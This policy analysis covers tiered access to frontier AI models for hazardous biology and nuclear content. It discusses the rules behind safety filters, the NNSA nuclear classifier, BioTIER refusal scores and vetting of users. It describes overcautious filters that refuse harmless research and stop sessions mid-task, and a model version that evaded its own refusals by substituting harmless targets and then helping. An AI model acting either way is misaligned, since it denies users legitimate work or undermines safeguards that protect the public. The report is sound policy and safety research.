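After the June order, G7 leaders discussed a possible system of trusted partners for access to US models, according to Reuters reporting cited in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. An agreement could let a British or Japanese agency vouch for its own country's hospitals and laboratories, which it knows better than American officials do. Countries outside the G7 would still depend on a decision in Washington.

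### Political use and secrecy

A government could use control over access to reward supporters or punish critics. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

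Courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), describes two rulings under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

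Because the June export order came only four months after the designation, some people suspected the government was targeting Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported this suspicion without endorsing it, and argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launching.

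The same suspicion could arise over decisions about individual users. An arms-control analyst may need a model's help to show that the government is misrepresenting a treaty violation. If officials reject the analyst's application for secret reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether they found a security risk or disliked the research.

Is-informed letters are a normal part of export control. The Commerce Department has often used them to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has sometimes turned them into public rules later. Secrecy makes more sense in those cases, because a published warning could alert the buyer. The June order, by contrast, affected every Fable user, and they all noticed when the model disappeared. Just Security points out that the department may have few alternatives to private orders unless the government adopts broader AI safety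 rules.

### Who reviews the company?

Companies have wide discretion too. Anthropic alone interprets the policies that let it withdraw access to its cybersecurity programme. A researcher who loses access can't appeal to an independent official or make a constitutional claim against a private company. The researcher can try OpenAI, but may have built months of work around Claude, and few companies have comparable models.

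When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, the company could challenge the label in court, and one judge ruled in its favour. If Anthropic labelled a small security firm a risk, the firm could probably challenge the label only under its contract.

A government's mistakes, however, can affect far more people. If Anthropic wrongly rejects a laboratory, only that laboratory loses a tool, but in June the Commerce Department removed a model from every laboratory in the world at once, and no competitor could offer the same model.

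Congress could divide decisions about access between agencies and companies so that neither decides alone. It could set the criteria in a public law and leave companies to check ordinary applicants. Agencies would review only requests for the most dangerous kinds of access, and would have to tell the company within a fixed time whether they objected. A rejected applicant could appeal to a reviewer with a security clearance, who could read the secret evidence and overrule either the agency or the company. The reviewer could discover that the agency had mistaken Ruth's colleague for someone else, without showing Ruth the file.

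This would cost money and slow down some applications. It would also need officials who understand the law as well as virology or network security, and the Energy Department already had trouble reviewing its own documents. But Anthropic has asked the government for a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and people Anthropic turns away could reasonably ask it for the same.

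## Whether hazardous content can be defined in advance

Someone has to write down what each tier may receive, no matter who controls access. Nuclear officials do this in classification guides. AI companies do it in the rules behind their safety filters, which Anthropic and some other developers call a filter's "constitution". (*Claude's Constitution* is a separate document about how the model should behave.) Both groups have to write rules for questions that nobody has asked yet.

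### From written rules to a working filter

Tomas, the derivative classifier in the invented Cake Office, checks each report against a guide. The biology filter on Fable 5 is a small AI model that doesn't consult a guide. Anthropic turns the filter's rules into examples and trains the model on them to tell allowed content from safeguarded content, so even a clear rule can fail if the examples represent it badly.

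*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight filter whose rules each list the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism, legal discussion and defensive analysis. The developers also write harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. A classification guide also lists unclassified topics, but its classifications don't depend on the reader's intent, so the amount of honey in the national cake is Confidential regardless of why someone wants to know it.

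Short rules leave many cases open. Berlin and Swanda (2026) measured how much detail helps in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Working at Cisco, they wrote long documents for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, three categories of ordinary content moderation. The harassment document has more than 300 lines of definitions, decision rules and worked examples. They had large AI models read the whole document before judging each conversation. This is closer to what Tomas does than to how a trained filter works.

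Models given one-paragraph definitions disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, while the leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 when given the full documents. People found the documents harder to apply than the models did. Three human reviewers disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three AI models. The gap was much smaller for hate speech, which most definitions capture in a sentence. Dual-use biology is probably more like non-violent crime, since it covers many different activities.

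Models that apply the document consistently will all make the same mistake if it puts the line in the wrong place, just as derivative classifiers repeat the mistakes of an overcautious guide. The smallest model Berlin and Swanda tested also disagreed about ten times as often as the larger ones, which matters because companies tend to use small, fast models as filters.

### Levels, gaps and revisions

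Classified topics have levels, but a filter often has only two outcomes. A company with several tiers therefore needs several filters, or one that sorts content into categories, like the filter on ChatGPT agent. People writing nuclear reports can also separate out the secret parts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they are to put these in a classified addendum when they want the public to see as much as possible. Fable's filter, by contrast, reroutes the whole request.

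The two systems differ most when a case is new. Nuclear staff can protect a document as Secret while they wait for a decision, but a filter has to decide before the user gets an answer. Anthropic allows for the filter's mistakes with a safety margin, so the filter also blocks requests that are very likely harmless but close to prohibited content. Blocking these requests resembles the temporary protection of a nuclear document, except that the user never gets a ruling.

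Berlin and Swanda propose finding gaps in the rules by having models from different companies apply them to the same conversation. If the results differ, the rules are probably incomplete. An AI system then drafts an amendment, a person accepts or changes it, and the models apply the amended rules to the conversation again. Each ruling becomes part of the document, much as the director's decisions become new topics in a guide.

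| | Classification guide | Rules behind a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| What an entry covers | A fact or group of facts | A kind of request or answer, often with its context |
| Possible outcomes | Unclassified, or one of three levels | Usually allowed or blocked |
| Who applies it | A trained official who signs the decision | Usually a small AI model trained on examples |
| A case nobody foresaw | Staff protect it as Secret while the director decides | The filter decides at once |
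| Revision | Officials review the guide at least every five years | The company can retrain the filter within weeks |
| Harmless pieces that add up | A topic can cover the combination | The filter needs to see the earlier messages |

A company that can revise its rules quickly can relax them as knowledge spreads. But a scientist whose question is refused one day and answered a few days later may never learn that the rules changed, whereas Tomas can cite the title and date of his guide.

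### Pieces that become sensitive together

In the Cake Office's guide, the amount of honey delivered to the bakery is Confidential only when combined with the number of cakes baked. Suppose the office offers the public a chatbot with a filter based on this guide. A customer asks how much honey the bakery receives and, three messages later, how many cakes it makes. A filter that checks one message at a time allows both answers, but one that checks the whole conversation can block the second.

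For this reason, Berlin and Swanda's models classify whole conversations. They give each one two labels, one for whether someone tried to cause harm or obtain harmful material and another for whether harmful material appeared. If a user asks for something dangerous and the AI system refuses, only the first label applies. A company that runs an access programme could still use that label to review the user's membership. However, no filter can detect whether the customer read the number of cakes in a newspaper.

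Nuclear officials have argued about this problem for decades. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) defended the "keystone" principle, which appeared in several Energy Department guides. When officials divide a secret into pieces, the principle requires them to classify at least one, so that nobody can assemble the whole from the others. By this reasoning, the Cake Office should have classified either the honey deliveries or the number of cakes from the start. The current regulations let Tomas classify the combination instead. For a large collection of similar facts, though, he needs a guide topic that covers it or a decision from the director.

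A company could apply the keystone principle by finding the step that makes a dangerous project possible and blocking help with it, while leaving the harmless steps open. It would then matter less whether the filter kept a record of everything else. This works only if such a step exists and people can't easily learn it elsewhere. The long, failure-prone work that most worried Anthropic's experts may have no such step.

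Quist also argued that releasing any number of unclassified facts does no damage, because releasing each one does none and zeros add up to zero. But Quist conceded in a footnote that this might fail if officials weigh risks against benefits, since the risks of several facts can add up while their benefits overlap. Dual-use answers fit this exception well. Suppose each of ten answers adds $2 of expected harm and would be worth $5 to a researcher on its own. Each seems worth giving. But if the answers overlap so much that all ten together are worth only $15, the company has accepted $20 of expected harm for $15 of benefit.

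Quist's rule also covers only compilations to which the compiler adds nothing, so it does not cover an answer in which a model picks out the relevant papers and explains which results matter.

### Where the comparison fails

Quist thought it generally futile to classify information whose spread the government couldn't control. Much of what a biology filter blocks is already in journals, and the company controls only the model's help in using it. That help is hard to list by topic. The Cake Office can write an entry for the amount of honey in a cake, but an entry for "working out why the cake didn't rise" might cover half the facts in an ordinary cookbook.

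The nuclear rules are also stricter about published information. If an employee with access to nuclear secrets copies something from the open literature that might be classified, a derivative classifier has to review the new document. An AI company that applied the same rule would have to block questions that people could answer at any library.

The writers whose reports Tomas reviews are mostly trying to follow the rules, and they can lose their jobs if they don't. But a filter's users include people who disguise what they want, so its rules have to cover wording and context as well as facts, and a dishonest user can claim any legitimate context they allow. A trained official's judgement is hard to replace because an official can ask the writer what a passage is for and check the answer.

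Filter developers have some of the same reasons for caution that led officials to over-classify. But they also have a commercial reason to correct their mistakes, because customers switch off a system that blocks too many legitimate conversations, as Berlin and Swanda note.

### The nuclear filter

A company can't easily write good rules about nuclear weapons, because the people who know which details matter may not tell it. Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear arsenal. In August 2025 they announced a filter they had developed together.

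NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then used what they had learned to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, so the company could build the filter without learning the secrets behind the list.

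Anthropic also had information to protect. It didn't want to give its users' conversations to the government, so the two sides tested the filter on invented prompts. Anthropic took examples from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. The company ran these through the filter and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

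#### What the error rates mean

In preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since all the errors were missed concerning prompts, about 73% of the test prompts must have been concerning (3.8% divided by 5.2%). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would still flag none of those 80 about one time in five.

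Even a 2% error rate would matter, because very few real users want a nuclear weapon. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear topics are dangerous (both numbers are invented). A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 95 dangerous conversations and almost 20,000 harmless ones.

#### What happened in use

Anthropic switched the filter on for a limited share of Claude's traffic, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the filter flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

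The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately entering concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the filter worked well on real conversations, but published no error rates for those conversations.

The filter was then an experimental monitoring tool, so a second check could correct its mistakes. If Anthropic used the same indicators to refuse requests, an arms-control analyst writing about a crisis might be among the first people it blocked. The company planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

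### BioTIER

No agency holds an equivalent list of secrets for biology, so outside researchers have proposed where the lines should go. In July 2026 SecureBio published *BioTIER*, which sorts questions into three sets and recommends who should get answers to each:

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow group of the highest-risk topics | Only vetted researchers who test safeguards |
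| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts by hand and approved each one by consensus. They tagged those that concern the pathogens and toxins the US government regulates most strictly. A company could use these tags to withhold such material even from verified scientists.

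SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Other AI models judged whether each response contained what the prompt asked for. SecureBio treated the user as a member of the public, so a model should have refused all 398 prompts in the first two sets and answered all 144 in the third.

In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 risky prompts, more than any other model. The best open-weight model refused 47.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest rate of any model. The paper notes that the cautious models' mistakes were mostly near the boundary between harmless and risky prompts, and argues that defining this boundary more clearly could reduce them.

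The models differed widely in which risky prompts they refused, and only ten of the 398 led every model to refuse at least seven times out of ten. One theme in the highest-risk set, which SecureBio leaves unnamed for safety, made up 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question about that theme, so several companies had apparently failed to foresee it.

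#### Changes within weeks

SecureBio tested four of the models again on 2 July:

| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The four models' answers to harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Google made Gemini much stricter about dangerous questions with little effect on ordinary users. These changes also mean a company can't rely on an old test to show that its filter still follows its written rules.

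#### How to read the scores

*BioTIER* found that most models rarely refuse harmless questions, while Wintermute and colleagues found high refusal rates for routine research tasks. The prompts may explain the difference. *BioTIER*'s harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than practical research work, and a model might explain viruses to a student but still refuse to help a virologist with research.

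A single refusal score is also of little use for checking tiers. A model for verified scientists that followed SecureBio's advice exactly would refuse the 249 highest-risk prompts and answer the 149 dual-use ones, for a score of 63%. A badly protected public model could get the same score by refusing the wrong questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 66% refusal rate on high-risk prompts, and a company designing tiers would need to know which prompts were in the other 34%.

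SecureBio acknowledges that its experts had to judge where the thresholds lie. The test records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or useful. It also presents questions one at a time, so it can't show how well a filter handles pieces of information that become dangerous when combined.

### The revision of Fable 5's filter

A company can improve its rules considerably once people start using them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the original filter and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

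Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then created new training examples from the rules and retrained the filter. Before announcing the change in August 2026, it checked that the filter still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

Anthropic describes biology requests as falling on a scale from clearly harmless, through a safety margin and dual-use research, to clearly harmful. It set the first filter's boundary far towards the harmless end. In the revised filter, it moved the boundary closer to dual-use research but kept a smaller safety margin.

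Anthropic reported that the filter intervened 85% less often in tests across the company's products, but this figure doesn't measure the filter's accuracy.

Suppose the old filter intervened 1,000 times, 900 times on harmless requests and 100 times on dual-use ones. An 85% reduction leaves 150 interventions. If the new filter still catches all 100 dual-use requests, it wrongly stops only 50 harmless ones. A student asking harmless questions would be stopped far less often, but a virologist asking only dual-use questions would be stopped as often as before. The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests either filter missed.

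Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said it would keep blocking dual-use requests from professional biologists and drug developers. These users need a second set of rules, like the one Anthropic now uses in its Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Grading data and tools

A company that grades answers by hazard has to make a new decision for every message. Other researchers would grade the data used to train specialised biological models, or the finished tools. Either can be graded once and then reviewed occasionally.

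Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. They grade data by what it could teach an AI model:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
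| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would bring their programs to the data in secure computing environments, and only results that passed a check could leave. There is some evidence that controlling data works. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks related to certain viruses when their developers left out data on those viruses.

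The levels assume that a model needs data about a particular trait to learn about that trait. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this may not hold, since some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If future models can infer dangerous traits from data in the lower levels, the scheme will need revision.

They also want rules that leave little room for local judgement, and criticise existing US policies that rely on what scientists "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment. But their own levels are defined by what data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model. They recognise that an expert body would have to turn these definitions into specific lists of viruses, data types and quantities, which would look much like a classification guide. They propose an independent board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The restrictions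 would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

The framework that Carter wrote with Greg Butchello for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) grades biological AI tools from level 1, very low risk, to level 4, high risk. A program that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules, for example, is at level 1. A model belongs at level 4 if it was trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and its developers have tested its predictions with new experiments. A tool may also deserve a higher level if it can produce designs unlike anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism.

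Access depends on both a tool's level and how the developer provides it. The framework allows looser checks on users when the developer hosts the tool and monitors its use than when users receive a full copy. For example, anyone could use a level 2 tool online, but only identifiable, legitimate users could download it.

This kind of grading suits a program that does one job. It would work badly for a general chatbot, which can both help a student revise for an exam and answer questions in *BioTIER*'s highest-risk set. If a company graded the whole chatbot by its most dangerous answer, the student would need a credential to get help with revision.

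### A model's own refusals

A company has to apply its written definition of hazardous content both in the model, which can refuse a request, and in a separate filter, which can block one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much these two safeguards can differ. Before releasing the model in November 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of it with different safeguards switched on or off.

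In one test, with the biology filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help getting around a biosecurity check. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio warned that a user might still be able to apply that help to something dangerous. A rule based only on whether the answer contained dangerous material might have missed this.

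After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test with the filters off. The filters had blocked every request in all the versions with full safeguards, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the weakness. SecureBio found it only because it could test the model without its filters.

A company may also switch off a model's usual filters for trusted users such as verified scientists. The model's own refusals then matter much more. A scientist can get help that the tier's rules forbid if the model refuses too little, and the credential is of little use if the model refuses too much, even with the filters off.

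The company therefore also has to train the model to follow each tier's rules. OpenAI has done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it can make more cautious about dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The same method might also let a model refuse fewer requests from users a company has verified.

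## Whether vetting picks out safe users

A company that loosens its filters for verified users has to predict how they will behave. Most of the evidence it collects about their identity and competence has little bearing on that:

| Check | Identity | Competence | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport and live selfie | Strong evidence | None | None |
| Work email address | Some evidence | Little | None |
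| Publications or certificates | Only if they belong to the applicant | Strong evidence | None |
| Sanctions and criminal lists | None | None | Finds only people already on a list |
| Reference from an employer | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Some evidence, from past behaviour at work |
| Government background investigation | Strong evidence | Little | Some evidence, from past behaviour |
| Plans for a specific project | None | Some evidence | Shows what the applicant intends, if the plans are honest |
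| Monitoring after approval | Little | Some evidence | Shows what the user has asked for so far |

Two proposals from 2026 combine these checks into a system. Both were written for specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, but a company could apply much of either to a chatbot's biology tier.

### Institutions that vouch for scientists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filters in biology are weak because software can compare a new design with known pathogens but can't reliably predict whether something unlike them would be dangerous. They would therefore focus more on the user, as banks do under know-your-customer rules when they check a customer's identity, refuse people on sanctions lists and then watch for suspicious payments. The three "tiers" in their design are layers of protection that apply to every user, not levels of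 access.

In the first layer, researchers apply through their university, company or laboratory, which confirms who they are and vouches for what they plan to do. The company hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts. When choosing them, it might look for a biosafety committee or a good record of following rules, and it would ask for more as the tool became more dangerous. It would also refuse anyone on government sanctions or terrorism lists, or with a conviction for biological weapons offences. Independent researchers could ask an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues think a refusal is a useful sign of risk, though it may only mean that the researcher knows nobody there.

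The second layer screens the tool's outputs for resemblance to known pathogens or harmful functions. A human reviewer compares any flagged output with the user's declared purpose. A scientist working on an influenza vaccine would probably produce designs that resemble viral proteins, so the reviewer would let the work continue. The same designs would look odd from someone who had signed up to study mitochondria.

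The third layer checks for patterns over time, such as repeated flags or work that drifts from the stated project. Enough of these signals trigger a review, and only a person can suspend the user.

The institution knows the scientist and the company sees how they use the tool, but neither has both kinds of information. Feldman and colleagues would therefore make both responsible. A user who broke the rules would lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouched for such users could lose access for all its staff. Companies would also share lists of people they had removed, so that they couldn't simply move to a competitor.

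The proposal leaves appeals to each company. This is a serious gap because, with a shared list, one company's mistake could shut a scientist out of every major tool. Feldman and colleagues concede that a government could set up a front institution, and that a real employee could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. They expect the system to work best against people acting alone.

### Matching the checks to the risk

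The framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for NTI is more specific about individual users. Its requirements depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the developer hosts it:

| Tool's risk level | Who may have a full copy | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
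| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user would have to pass an automatic check of an email address or phone number and show a link to a relevant institution or group. A university email address or a reasonable explanation could be enough to show the link.

To show a reason for access, the user would also have a phone or video call with the host or provide a government identity document. The host would look for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. It might require a short course on preventing misuse, if one exists.

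For a specific project, the host would check documents such as a grant award or evidence of institutional oversight, and could also contact a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those of companies that make DNA to order, which often want a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a risky order. Carter accepts lighter checks because a software tool supplies a design and no physical material.

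The call to a colleague is probably the most useful check on the list, because it takes little effort and a lone attacker would have to recruit an accomplice or invent one. The lowest standard is much weaker, since almost every university student could meet it. A scientist with a real grant, a helpful colleague and a harmful aim could meet even the highest standard.

Carter's interviewees also worried about shutting out scientists at new or poorly funded institutions. One wanted a person to decide who gets access so that unusual applicants could explain themselves, but an attacker can also give a plausible explanation.

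### Vetting 100,000 applicants

Malicious applicants are presumably rare, and this makes them hard to find even with good checks. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a biology tier and 10 of them are malicious. The table shows three ways of setting the checks, with invented error rates:

| Vetting | Malicious applicants it rejects | Legitimate applicants it rejects | Malicious users who pass | Legitimate users turned away | Malicious share of those accepted |
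|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 0.5% | 6 | About 500 | 1 in 16,600 |
| Moderate | 80% | 5% | 2 | About 5,000 | 1 in 47,500 |
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 1 | About 20,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

Moving from moderate to strict vetting stops one more attacker and turns away about 15,000 more honest people. Under moderate vetting, only eight of the roughly 5,000 rejected applicants are malicious, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is malicious. Companies that share lists of users they have removed for misuse should therefore leave ordinary rejections off those lists.

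Moderate vetting still cuts the share of attackers to about a fifth of what it was. If the help is worth $20,000 to each legitimate user, as in the earlier virology example, vetting changes the company's decision only when the expected harm per attacker is between about $200 million and $950 million. Below that range, the company could help all applicants without vetting, and above it, even the vetted group is too risky.

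The table also assumes that rejected attackers give up. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success and all 10 attackers tried three times, about five would pass instead of two. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cybersecurity programme try again after seven days. This helps people who forgot a document, but reviewers should look at earlier applications as well as the new one.

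The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation for lie-detector tests. In its example, 10 of 10,000 government employees are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, while a test that failed only 39 loyal employees would miss eight spies. Both results assume a more accurate test than the research supported.

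The National Research Council concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen staff, and that if they used it at all, a failed test should only lead to further investigation. Doctors similarly follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. An access programme could do the same by having a reviewer phone the head of a laboratory before rejecting an applicant with weak documents. This might prevent the rejection of many of the 5,000 legitimate applicants, since many would have failed for lack of paperwork, but it would not stop the two attackers whose documents were good.

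A company can't easily learn its error rates. It knows how many people it has rejected, but an attacker who passes vetting and behaves carefully looks like any other customer.

### The scientists Anthropic blocked

The five biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 show how hard it is to judge real scientists. The users had got round the company's regional blocks, and it banned their accounts. It learned a fair amount about where they worked:

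| Research | What Anthropic knew about affiliation | Evidence about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | Apparently civilian researchers, but the work was planned for a military institute | Similar work can lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous virus |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher in a credible institution, who probably had access to virus samples | Could help scientists recognise natural pandemic strains; the plan was at an early stage |
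| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | The grant application focused on weakening the virus |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | A state-supported research programme | The stated aim was painkillers and other medicines, but the same methods could produce harmful compounds |
| Redesigning toxins | A national research programme | Largely therapeutic aims, but the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports |

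Anthropic did not name the people, institutions or countries. It described the users as working scientists and did not say that they intended harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". But Andrew Weber, a former senior Pentagon official who read the report before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which the published evidence does not establish.

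The filters also treated the cases differently. They blocked the chikungunya grant application and limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. They let most of the venom and toxin work through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. In the poxvirus case, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour.

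Vetting might not have done much better, because these people were competent and appeared to have real projects at real institutions. Several could probably have met NTI's criteria if they had lived in countries where Anthropic offers Claude. Asking their institutions to vouch for them would have helped little in at least four of the cases, because the research belonged to a state or military programme whose managers would presumably have approved of it.

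The company would then have to decide which institutions to trust. Anthropic treated the military institute as a warning sign, which seems reasonable, though military researchers also develop vaccines. Banning every institution linked to a hostile government would mostly stop harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with such institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

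### What security clearances missed

Governments have tried to predict people's conduct for much longer than AI companies have, and with far more information. Their best-known failures show what can go wrong with security clearances, but not how often clearances work, since most cleared people never leak anything.

In 1941, the physicist Klaus Fuchs received clearance to work on Britain's atomic project, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a post on the British government's history blog. He later joined the Manhattan Project. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates his offer to spy for the Soviet Union to 1942. If both dates are right, Britain cleared him before he offered to spy, so even a perfect investigation could have found only signs that he might later become a spy.

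Reynolds (2003) reported in *How atom spy slipped security net* that the security service MI5 never properly investigated Fuchs, despite information from Germany that he had been a Communist Party member. But a strict rule against former Communists might also have excluded loyal refugees who had opposed the Nazis. Intercepted messages eventually exposed Fuchs, and in 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Britain then introduced much more intrusive vetting for atomic work.

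Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is usually remembered as someone whom vetting wrongly excluded. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to deny him access to Restricted Data, largely because of his character and his associations with Communists (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). A review board had already found him loyal. Henry Smyth, the only dissenter, pointed out in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the commission had to "look into the future", and he did not think Oppenheimer was a security risk (Smyth, 1954).

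In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She did so because the commission had used an unfair process that broke its own rules. Mistakes like this are hard to correct because people who have lost access can't show that they would have used it well.

In the anthrax case, even the identity of the attacker is in dispute. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. The FBI first pursued the scientist Steven Hatfill, but it later cleared him, and the government agreed to pay him millions of dollars. The FBI concluded instead that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so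 no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The Justice Department stood by the conclusion about Ivins, which also rested on other evidence, such as his late hours in the laboratory.

If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was a highly skilled scientist with a genuine identity, a respected employer and a vaccine project. A panel that later studied Ivins's psychiatric records concluded that they should have disqualified him from a clearance. But the panel knew the FBI had accused him, whereas an official vetting hundreds of scientists would not know which troubled person to worry about. If the FBI was wrong about Ivins too, its investigation harmed two innocent scientists and missed the attacker.

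Jack Teixeira was a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who posted secret documents on the chat platform Discord. NBC10 Boston's *Why Did Mass. Leak Suspect Jack Teixeira Have Access to Classified Documents?* reported that his school had suspended him over comments about guns and violence, and that he had repeatedly been refused a firearms licence. He still received one of the highest US clearances in 2021. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), investigators had found some negative information, but officials judged him suitable overall. They didn't pass the information to his unit, which might otherwise have watched him more closely.

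### Limiting access to a task or project

One response to these failures is to limit what each user can get, since some bad users will pass vetting. Teixeira's case shows how easily such limits fail. He had to maintain a secret network but had no need to read the intelligence on it. Many of his colleagues thought that a clearance and a login let people read whatever they could find, and his unit encouraged computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) reported that the Air Force disciplined 15 people after the leak and reformed its need-to-know procedures.

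The need-to-know rule traditionally relies on whoever hands over a document to ask why the recipient wants it. The Department of the Air Force Inspector General thought this no longer worked when staff could find documents on a network on their own. An AI model could restore this check, because it receives every request and could compare it with the user's approved project. A company could also end access when the project ended.

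This would limit users whose questions stray from their work. It would not have stopped Fuchs from passing on secrets he needed for his job. It also would not help with the bird flu researcher Anthropic blocked, since an honest description of that project would have covered the sensitive questions.

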